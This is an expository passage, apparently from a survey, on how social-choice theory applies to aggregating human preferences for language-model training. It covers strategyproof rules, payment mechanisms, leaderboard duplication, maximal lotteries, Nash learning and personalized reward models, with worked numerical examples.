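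Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one labeler can destroy almost all the welfare the group could have had. Suppose each labeler must report a weight vector of length at most 1. Ten labelers each give the first of three features a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1. Response a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and response b has (0, 0.01, 0.995).

The true total is 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. The eleventh labeler can claim to care only about the third feature, which nobody actually values, and give it a weight of 1. The reported total for b is then 0.995, so b wins. That labeler gains 0.01, while total welfare falls by 0.98.

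This lie works because the ten honest labelers report that their preferences are weak. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would defeat it, but would also erase real differences in how much people care. Scaling would not defeat the lie in the two-labeler example, where b still wins. In an ordinary pooled fit, a person's influence on each pair can't exceed their share of the judgments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite worth 1 to them, the same second choice worth 0.99, and almost no use for anything else. The shared second choice has a total utility of 9.9. A dictatorship is strategyproof, but it picks the dictator's favourite, which has a total utility of about 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed options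 can be strategyproof without a dictator, but both options might be worthless to everyone.

### Why medians resist exaggeration

Misreporting is easier to prevent when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point along a line. Suppose five people want a chatbot's answers to be 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 words long.

If the developer uses the average, answers will be 350 words long. The person who wants 400 can claim to want 650, which raises the average to 400. The others have similar reasons to exaggerate, so the reports move towards the extremes.

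The median is 200, and nobody can get a length they prefer by lying. The person who wants 400 is already above the median, so claiming to want 650 or 6,500 changes nothing. They can move the median only by reporting less than 200, which would lower it. Likewise, the people who want shorter answers can only raise it. The person who wants 200 already gets the length they want.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that any rule that uses only people's favourite points, treats everyone alike and is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences returns the median of the reports combined with some extra numbers that the designer fixes in advance. For example, if the extra numbers are two zeros, the rule returns the second-lowest of the five reports, 150. A designer can therefore favour shorter answers without giving anyone a reason to lie.

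The three-option example is also single-peaked, and the median favourite is A because 60% of contributors rank it first. If a developer asked only for favourites and took the median, the result would be the majority's choice instead of the Borda winner, and contributors would have no way to express the lie about C.

### A median of fitted weights

Language models vary in many ways at once, so Kleine Buening and colleagues take a separate median for each feature. Their method has three steps:

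1. Fit each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone, with a margin of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the uncertainty allows.

They assume that the developer can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights were known exactly, the best model would push a feature as high as possible when its median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative, so only the sign of each median would matter. A labeler who likes a feature already gives it a positive weight, and exaggerating that weight can't change the median's sign.

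With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. The limit on what a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The comparisons also have to cover every direction in which a lie might push the model, not just the good responses.

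These requirements are hard to meet. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features, so each labeler would have to judge about 410,000 pairs to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. Real features are also linked. A more detailed answer is usually longer, for example, so a developer can't adjust detail and length independently.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Their proof needs the median weight to approach the average weight, which happens for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose there are three equally common types of labeler and three features that each range from −1 to 1. Each type gives a different feature a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −1.

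| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second type | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Third type | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The median method sets all three features to −1, which gives everyone a utility of −1, even though setting them all to 1 would give everyone a utility of 1. Every labeler would prefer that alternative, and hiring more labelers doesn't change this.

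### Answering like a random contributor

The ordinary pooled fit can itself be strategyproof if the system using it picks each option with the probability that the fitted utility predicts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study such a system, which repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the features in the fit, and that the questions the system faces have the same distribution as those in the training data.

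They prove that such a system gives each contributor the same average utility as one that draws a random contributor for every question and copies that person's answer. The two are equal because the fit's prediction errors cancel for each feature, and utilities are sums of features. If contributors answer consistently, lying can only make the system copy answers the liar likes less.

In the three-option example, suppose the 60% group has utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and the system chooses once between each pair. When everyone is honest, the group's total utility from the three choices is 0.40 higher than coin flips would give. If all its members lie about B and C, the advantage falls to 0.10.

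The same lie helped the contributor who told it earlier because the highest-scoring option was certain to be chosen. Ordinary RLHF is closer to that case, since its last stage turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. The result also requires consistent answers. A contributor who is unsure can still gain by answering as if certain.

A system that copies random contributors never settles on a compromise, which can lower average utility. In the example with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, returning a random person's favourite gives an average utility of 7.4, while always returning B gives 9.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

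They found much smaller losses when they applied the rule to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which considerations count in an option's favour but weighted them differently. These calculations assume the recorded choices are honest, so they measure the losses from the rule but not whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

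Wojtowicz and colleagues also adapt a classic description of all strategyproof rules. Under any such rule, each contributor in effect chooses their favourite from a menu of outcomes, and the menu depends only on what others report. Contributors can't gain by lying, because a lie doesn't change their menu and may get them a worse outcome from it.

### Charging people for their influence

If participants can pay money, a designer can offer every outcome at a price. The best-known way to set the prices is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

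For example, suppose three departments of a company must share one version of a model: A, B or C. The table gives the value of each version in thousands of dollars.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Support | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 55 |

B has the highest total. Without Legal, the other two departments would choose C, which is worth 55 to them together. They get only 40 from B, so Legal pays the difference, 15. Without Sales, the others would choose A, which is worth 60 to them, but they get 30 from B, so Sales pays 30. Without Support, the others would still choose B, so Support pays nothing.

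Legal would prefer A if there were no charge, and could make A win by claiming A is worth 65. But A is worth only 10 to the others, so Legal's charge would rise to 55 − 10 = 45. Its net benefit would be 50 − 45 = 5, compared with 30 − 15 = 15 if it reports honestly.

The same argument works for any numbers. A participant's net benefit is their own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that their report can't affect. So they want the outcome that maximizes the sum of their true value and the others' reported values, and the rule picks that outcome if they tell the truth. They don't need to know what the others will report or whether the others are honest.

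Participants need to be able to pay, and the rule assumes that their benefit can be measured in money and equals the value they receive minus what they pay. It also treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. This may be reasonable for departments of one company, but among the public it would give more weight to people who can afford to spend more.

VCG doesn't prevent collusion either. If Legal and Sales both claim that B is worth 100 to them, B wins and neither pays anything, because either claim would be enough for B to win without the other.

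*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. The platform maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

Without charges, a group can usually gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group gives its least favourite response a positive value, it can always gain by reporting a lower one, whatever the other groups do. The lower report makes training move probability towards responses the group likes more. Their version of the VCG charge ensures honesty by charging each group the amount by which its participation reduces the rest of the objective, including the penalty. They also show that when the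 trained model responds smoothly to the reports, any other charge that ensures honesty differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect.

Calculating the charge exactly requires one extra training run per group, to find which model the others would have chosen. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which preserves the incentive to report honestly but can produce negative charges. Comparing the final model with versions saved during the main run requires no extra training, but it no longer guarantees honesty.

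The idea was tested on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones. Without charges, a group did better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group. With charges, honest reporting gave the best result in every case. The experiment tried only these two kinds of misreporting and chose from a limited set of blended models, so most of the support for the method comes from the proof.

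Sun and colleagues also avoid the question of whose units to use. They scale every reward model so that its highest value is 1, or its values add up to 1, and treat a unit of scaled reward as worth the same amount of money to every member of every group. An analyst makes the same choice when rescaling ratings, but here it also determines what people pay.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, would charge individual labelers. Each labeler reports a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. In their example, one labeler's true view of two answers is 60–40, and everyone else's is 20–80. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales these to add up to 1. Honest reports produce 33–67. If the first labeler instead reports about 87–13, the result becomes 60–40, that labeler's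 true view, no matter how many people disagree.

Park and colleagues remove this incentive by charging labelers for moving the result away from other people's reports. Companies normally pay labelers, so this reverses the usual arrangement. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge through taxes or that a large AI company could build it into its payments. A company could offer a fixed fee and deduct the charge, but labelers who care little about the model might then report whatever keeps the deduction small.

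### Paying for honesty when no answer can be checked

VCG is designed for people who care about the result. Many paid raters care little about it and would rather click quickly than read carefully. A company can check some answers against known facts, but not answers about taste. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, names peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum as methods for such cases.

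A simple bonus for agreeing with another rater encourages people in the minority to misreport their preferences. In the three-option example, someone in the 40% group who honestly chooses B over A will match a random contributor 40% of the time, but they would match 60% of the time if they chose A instead.

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses each rater's report to predict another rater's report and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. Suppose half of all responses are good, and careful raters judge 80% of responses correctly. A careful rater who finds a response good should expect a 68% chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that a second careful rater will agree. The mechanism therefore turns a report of "good" into a 68% prediction that the other rater will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a 32% prediction.

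The payment is one dollar minus the square of the prediction error. If the other rater says "good", a prediction of 68% earns 1 − 0.32², or about $0.90. If the other says "bad", it earns 1 − 0.68², or about $0.54. On average, a rater who has read the response earns $0.78 by being honest and $0.65 by lying, and one who answers without reading earns $0.72. Honest effort therefore pays if reading takes less than six cents' worth of the rater's time. If it takes more, the company can multiply all the payments to make up for it.

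The calculation assumes that the company knows how common good responses are and how accurate raters are, and that the other raters are honest. If everyone always says "good" without reading, everyone earns $0.90, which is more than honest raters get. VCG makes honesty a good strategy whatever others do, but peer prediction guarantees this only when the other raters are honest.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, doesn't require the company to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of people choose B but the typical prediction was 30%, B's score is log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. A's score is log(0.60/0.70) = −0.15, even though more people chose it. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

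The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers B will typically expect B to be more popular than others expect, so they should also expect its actual popularity to exceed the average prediction. Prelec proved that honest answers are then an equilibrium in a large enough group if everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and updates them rationally, which is a strong assumption to make about people paid by the hour to compare chatbot responses.

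Both methods protect minority opinions better than a bonus for agreement, but neither accounts for a contributor's stake in the trained model. An activist who wants to change a chatbot's politics may misreport even if it means losing a few cents per answer.

Influence over the result can serve as a reward for such people. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback over many rounds and adjusts each worker's weight after each one, aiming to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment. If the platform judges honesty by agreement with other workers, it will mistake a consistent minority for bad raters, as the reliability models do.

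### When the people who supply the options are strategic

Even if every contributor reports honestly, whoever chooses the options can change the result. In the three-option example, B finishes ahead of A only when C is on the list. A company that makes B could therefore win by entering C, a version of B that everyone likes less.

That tactic depends on disagreement among voters. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that submitting identical copies of a model can help a company even when all voters have the same underlying preferences and follow the Bradley–Terry model. On a leaderboard with a limited number of votes, each model's score is partly luck. Each copy gives the company another chance at a lucky score, and the company benefits from its best result.

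If ten companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one of them submits five copies of its model, there are 14 models and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In general, a company with k copies and n − 1 rivals wins with probability k/(k + n − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

Submitting copies of a model can raise its rank on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, because the models there are close in quality. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. They simulated votes using the platform's published scores as the models' true quality, and some models rose by seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The very best and very worst models gained little. Singh and colleagues had earlier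 submitted identical models to the real platform, and one finished several places above the other, although the margins of error on their scores overlapped.

A platform can't easily ban copies, because a company can disguise them with small changes. Hays and colleagues instead propose a mechanism called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each company ranks its own models before the votes come in. The platform fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual, then lowers the score of any model that outscores one its company ranked above it.

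Suppose a company submits two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first gets a fitted score of 1,210 and the second gets 1,230, the platform lowers the second to 1,210. If the first gets 1,230 and the second gets 1,210, the platform changes neither. In both cases, the company's best score is the first copy's score. Since the company can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, submitting two gives it no better chance of a high score than submitting one.

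An extra copy still affects the fit slightly, because every other model now has a new opponent. Hays and colleagues prove that a company can gain at most on the order of 1/√s by departing from one copy per model, where s is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve this limit. Their proof also requires a large number of models, so that no single new model matters much. In the simulations, the average gain from copying was close to zero, although a few models rose by about two places.

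The mechanism also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless companies were very poor judges of their own models. But a company may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its better model is closed and has no chance of finishing first overall, while its slightly weaker model is open and could win the category for open models. If the company ranks them honestly, an unluckily low score for the closed model will also lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues solve this by applying the correction separately within each category, which requires the platform to define the categories in advance.

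They acknowledge that companies could still exploit a leaderboard that accepts new models over time. A company could submit copies one by one, watch their scores, and rank each new copy above the previous ones until one scored well by chance. The mechanism also doesn't stop the maker of B from entering C. That maker would honestly rank B above C, so the platform would leave B's score unchanged, and B would still finish ahead of A.

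## What can be returned instead of one vector?

Entering C helps the maker of B because a fitted score averages an option's results over all its opponents. A developer could instead choose directly from the head-to-head results, or keep several utility vectors, one for each group or even each person, and decide openly how to combine them.

### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin (the share preferring one option minus the share preferring the other). In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), Brandl and Brandt credit the rule to Peter Fishburn (1984) and an early version to Germain Kreweras (1965).

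The rule is easiest to understand as a game. Two players each secretly name an option, and the second pays the first the majority margin of the first player's option over the second's. If the margin is negative, the first player pays instead. Because the game is symmetric, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some randomized strategy never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. The probabilities in that strategy are a maximal lottery.

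In the Condorcet cycle with three equal groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. Suppose a player names A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The player's average payoff is (c − b)/3 against an opponent who always names A, (a − c)/3 against one who always names B, and (b − a)/3 against one who always names C. None of these is negative only if all three probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each option probability 1/3.

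In an uneven cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11.

In the running example, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on A, as it does for any Condorcet winner. A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.2, so always naming A never loses, while any lottery that sometimes names B or C loses on average to an opponent who always names A. Removing C doesn't change this result, and neither does comparing some pairs more often than others, as long as each pair has enough judgments to estimate its margin.

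Brandl and Brandt prove that only this rule meets two consistency conditions and some technical ones. First, if two electorates could each choose the same lottery, the combined electorate must be able to choose it too. Second, if an option is replaced by several clones (options that every voter ranks next to one another), the clones must split that option's probability in the proportions they would get in a vote among themselves. They also show that no rule without randomness can both meet the first condition and keep clones from affecting other options.

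Near-copies that voters don't always rank together are harder to handle, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey. Suppose b beats a by a margin of 0.001, so the lottery always returns b. Suppose we then add a near-copy of a that loses to a and beats b, each by the same margin of 0.001. The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, and b's probability falls from 1 to 1/3, however small those margins are.

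### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed for language models, applies the same game to whole models instead of single options. The developer first trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Because it evaluates both responses together, it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model.

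With one prompt, a short list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, which a linear program can compute. Real models can write too many responses for that, so developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the model against versions of itself. They usually penalize both players for moving away from the starting model, which also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

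Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the lowest distortion (worst-case loss of average welfare) that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. Let π be the model that Nash learning returns and π* the permitted model with the highest average welfare. Since π wins at least half the time against every permitted model, it does so against π*. If x is a response from π and y a response from π*, then on average

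p(x,y) − 1/2 ≥ 0

The linear bound on win rates from the discussion of distortion gives, for every pair,

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ s·W(x) − c·W(y)

Averaging over the responses of both models gives 0 ≤ s·W(π) − c·W(π*). Dividing by c, we get W(π*) ≤ K·W(π), where K = s/c as before. The proof for the Borda count has to use the linear bounds twice, so its guarantee is only K².

The argument doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. It also holds when a limit on KL divergence keeps models close to a reference, provided π* obeys the same limit. Nash learning therefore avoids the exponential losses that RLHF can suffer. In the earlier example, where a few people's love of Y led RLHF to favour it over X, Nash learning would favour X, which wins 71% of direct comparisons with Y. But the proof assumes an exact equilibrium and correct comparison shares. In practice, self-play only approximates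 the equilibrium, and a preference model must estimate the shares from limited data.

### The power of a bare majority

A maximal lottery can ignore a large minority. If everyone in the running example answers consistently and the group that prefers A shrinks from 51% to 49% of contributors, the lottery switches from always returning A to always returning B, regardless of how much either group cares.

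The two sets of utilities from the discussion of average welfare show when this matters. The 60% group prefers A to B in both, but it likes them almost equally in one (1 and 0.9) and likes A far more in the other (1 and 0.1). The table gives the average welfare from each method when people's choices are fairly consistent (β = 20).

| Utilities of the 60% group | Bradley–Terry fit (picks B) | Maximal lottery (picks A) |
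|---|---|---|
| A and B almost equal | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| A far above B | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The lottery does worse than the fit in the first row, where the majority gives up little by accepting B and the minority gains a lot. In the second row, the fit does worse by a larger factor. A worst-case guarantee protects against losses like the fit's 0.18 but doesn't ensure a better result in a typical case. The guarantee also isn't strong here, because K is 10 at β = 20.

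Noisier answers improve the lottery's result, as they improved the fit's. At β = 5, A wins only 38% of comparisons with B when the majority likes the two almost equally, so the lottery returns B. It still returns A when the majority likes A far more than B.

### Recovering groups from unlabelled data

Another option is to fit a *mixture*, which assumes that the data come from a few groups, each with its own utility vector, and estimates the vectors and the size of each group. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the case where nobody recorded who made each comparison. They proved that if there are at least five options and two groups, each following the Bradley–Terry model, the comparison shares almost always determine the mixture, apart from which group is labelled first.

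Four options aren't enough because they leave more unknowns than pairs. Two utility vectors over n options have 2(n − 1) free gaps, and the relative size of the groups adds one more unknown. Four options therefore give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairs, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 pairs. Having more pairs than unknowns doesn't by itself rule out several solutions, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that there is normally only one.

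"Almost always" here refers to *generic* identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that *strict* identifiability requires a unique answer for every possible mixture, while *generic* identifiability allows exceptions that together have zero volume in the space of possibilities. One exception is a population in which half the people have utilities u and the other half have −u, since every comparison then splits evenly whatever u is. Because the theorem allows such exceptions, it is compatible with the earlier proofs that no method can always recover average welfare from anonymous comparisons.

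Mixtures close to an exception produce nearly the same shares as one another, so an analyst would need a lot of data to tell them apart. The theorem also assumes exactly two groups and the right noise model, and an analyst can't be sure of either. With more groups, or no fixed number, very different populations can produce identical shares.

### Reward models that vote

An analyst can also look for any set of reward models that reproduces the disagreement, without trying to find the real groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each reward model a weight, which counts toward whichever response the model scores higher. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, each response's share of the weight matches the share of comparisons it won.

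Two reward models can match the shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 in the running example, which no single vector could. One ranks the options A, B, C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 40%. In this case we can also recover the real groups from the shares, because no other mixture of rankings produces the same shares.

A small set of reward models is enough for an approximate match. Suppose we pick k contributors at random and give each a reward model that reproduces their preferences. On a pair with a true share of p, the squared error of their vote share averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k contributors must do at least as well as this average. Twenty-five models can therefore have a mean squared error of at most 0.01, a typical error of about 10 percentage points, no matter how many people contributed.

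Such a set exists, but Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and every share known exactly. Their practical method trains one reward model on the shares, then trains each further model on the remaining errors, adjusting all the weights after each addition. It needs several judgments on each pair, but no record of who made them.

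On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human judgments, two to four reward models were enough to match the shares on new prompts better than any single model's votes could. The gains levelled off at about six models. A single model's votes are a weak benchmark because each vote predicts a share of 0 or 1, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can predict shares in between. In the running example, the best single vote has a mean squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.031 for the fit. The stronger argument for a set of models is that each can have a coherent ranking that some contributors might hold, whereas nobody holds the fit's ranking of B, A, C.

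A calibrated set could still include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the result rarely applies when disagreement is common. It guarantees that the removed models have at most a tenth of the total weight only if each of them disagrees with people more than 11 times as often as the best single model does. No model can do that if the best one disagrees more than 9% of the time. In the four datasets, the average majority was between 63% and 84%, so even the best model would disagree with at least 16% of judgments.

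Developers can train a language model on each reward model in the set, then show users one response from each, combine the responses into a consensus statement, or let users choose the model they prefer. In the running example, showing both A and B would give everyone access to their favourite. Ge and colleagues formalize this idea as *top-choice welfare*, which counts only each person's favourite among the responses shown.

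The system could instead pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. This preserves variety but, like the random dictatorship described earlier, never settles on a compromise. The models can also match how the population splits on every pair of options and still give the wrong mix of favourites. For example, the earlier population was split evenly between A, B, C and C, B, A. Two equally weighted models that rank the options B, A, C and C, A, B would match it on every pair, but the system would return B half the time, even though B is nobody's favourite.

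### A utility for each person

If the data record which comparisons came from the same person, an analyst can estimate a utility for each person. The main difficulty is that most people supply very few comparisons. In 2024, Park and colleagues analysed the resulting trade-off. Pooling people with different tastes biases the estimates, while fitting each person alone makes them unreliable. They proposed learning a shared set of features from everyone's data and fitting only the weights on those features separately for each person. When even that would take too much data, they proposed grouping similar people.

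Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, reduce the number of personal weights further. In one version of their method, everyone's utility is a mixture of K shared prototypes:

uᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁g₁(x) + … + wᵢₖgₖ(x)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the prototype utilities, and person i's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The system learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, then keeps them fixed when a new user arrives. With two prototypes, it has to estimate only one number for them, because the second weight is 1 minus the first.

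The method worked well on a dataset where a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. The table shows how often each method predicted people's choices.

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| An earlier personalized method | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, with 10 comparisons per new person | 92.8% | 91.6% |

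This was an easy test, because the researchers' dataset defined preferences by length alone and included only two types of people. On real preferences between images, PAL was 2 to 2.5% more accurate than the previous best model. A person whose tastes don't resemble any mixture of the prototypes will get a poor fit no matter how many comparisons they supply.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced *variational preference learning*, which doesn't require a fixed list of prototypes. An encoder network reads several comparisons from the same person and summarizes them as a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. A second network uses these numbers to score responses for that person. The system can therefore adapt to a new user without retraining, and can choose the questions that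 would most reduce its uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities could have very different scales for different people, so they added a step to keep the scores within common bounds.

The second network can learn to ignore the summary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in every run on a dataset with four types of simulated user. The supposedly personal model applied the same utility to everyone. The 8-billion-parameter version predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary pooled fit.

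Kim and Kim's remedy is to create an imaginary opposite for each person by reversing all of that person's choices, then train the encoder to give the two people opposite summaries. The encoder can't do this if it ignores the choices. This training, along with other changes to the networks, raised accuracy to 62.2%. With only two types of user, the improvement was about one percentage point. The users' choices came from GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so how much real people would benefit is uncertain. Kim and Kim show that developers need to check whether a personalized model's predictions depend on the user.

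### Combining separate utilities openly

An analyst who has separate utilities can choose the voting rule instead of getting it as a by-product of the fit. The most common choice is the average. *Max-min* chooses the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility, as in MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Nash welfare* chooses the option with the highest product of everyone's utilities. These three rules can choose different options even when there are only two people.

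| | First person | Second person | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **21** |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 16 |

The average is highest for X because the first person gains a lot from it. Max-min selects Z, and would even if the first person's utility for X were a million. The product is highest for Y. Moving from Z to Y raises the first person's utility by 75% and lowers the second's by 25%, so the product rises. Moving from Y to X raises the first person's utility by 43% but lowers the second's by 67%, so the product falls.

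Each rule also depends on how people's scales compare. If we multiply the second person's utilities by 10, the average now favours Z and max-min favours X, while the product still favours Y because it rises tenfold for every option. If we instead add 10 to each of the second person's utilities, max-min and the product switch to X.

Comparisons can't rule out such a shift, as the discussion of average welfare explained. Nash welfare also requires positive utilities. A developer could measure utility as the gain over a fallback, such as the starting model's usual response, but the result would then depend on the fallback.

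Protecting the worst-off can greatly reduce average welfare. When the majority in the running example likes A far more than B, max-min chooses B, which raises the worst-off group's utility from 0 to 0.1 but lowers average welfare from 0.60 to 0.18. Max-min also ignores the size of each group, so whoever decides which groups count has a lot of influence over the result.

Ge and colleagues describe a more gradual alternative, which subtracts a multiple α of the standard deviation from the average. In the table, this rule favours X when α is below 0.2, Y when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and Z when it is above 0.5. But a large penalty can violate unanimity. With α at 2, an option worth 5 to one person and 9 to the other scores 7 − 2 × 2 = 3 and loses to Z, although both people prefer it to Z.

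Wojtowicz and colleagues consider the case where utilities are weighted sums of features. They show that pursuing goals such as maximizing total utility, limiting harm to any participant or preventing misreporting means choosing from the same set of possible effects on people. Before training, a developer could therefore compare how each goal would affect each group.

### The costs of keeping people separate

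Personal utilities require more from each user. Ten or twenty comparisons may be enough for a system like PAL, but users have to make them before they see much benefit. Kim and Kim acknowledge that this can be a burden and may seem unnecessary to users, and suggest learning preferences from ordinary conversations instead.

Variational preference learning would make privacy harder to protect because it needs to know which choices came from the same person, even though it doesn't need names or demographic details. A profile accurate enough to predict someone's preferences could also reveal political or religious views they never chose to share. A calibrated set of reward models avoids this by using only the share of people who prefer each response.

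Personalization could also narrow what each user sees. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce people's existing views, and note calls to limit it. The work on calibrated reward models keeps the set small partly for this reason. Personalization has an advantage over pooling when people might misreport their preferences. If someone's answers affect only their own model, lying mostly makes that model worse for them.

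Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. If one user asks for help with something that could harm another, giving each of them a separate utility doesn't determine whether the model should help. A hospital that uses AI to allocate kidneys can't give every patient their preferred policy. Developers also need common limits on personalization and a default for people who haven't expressed preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest starting new users from the average of everyone already in the data.
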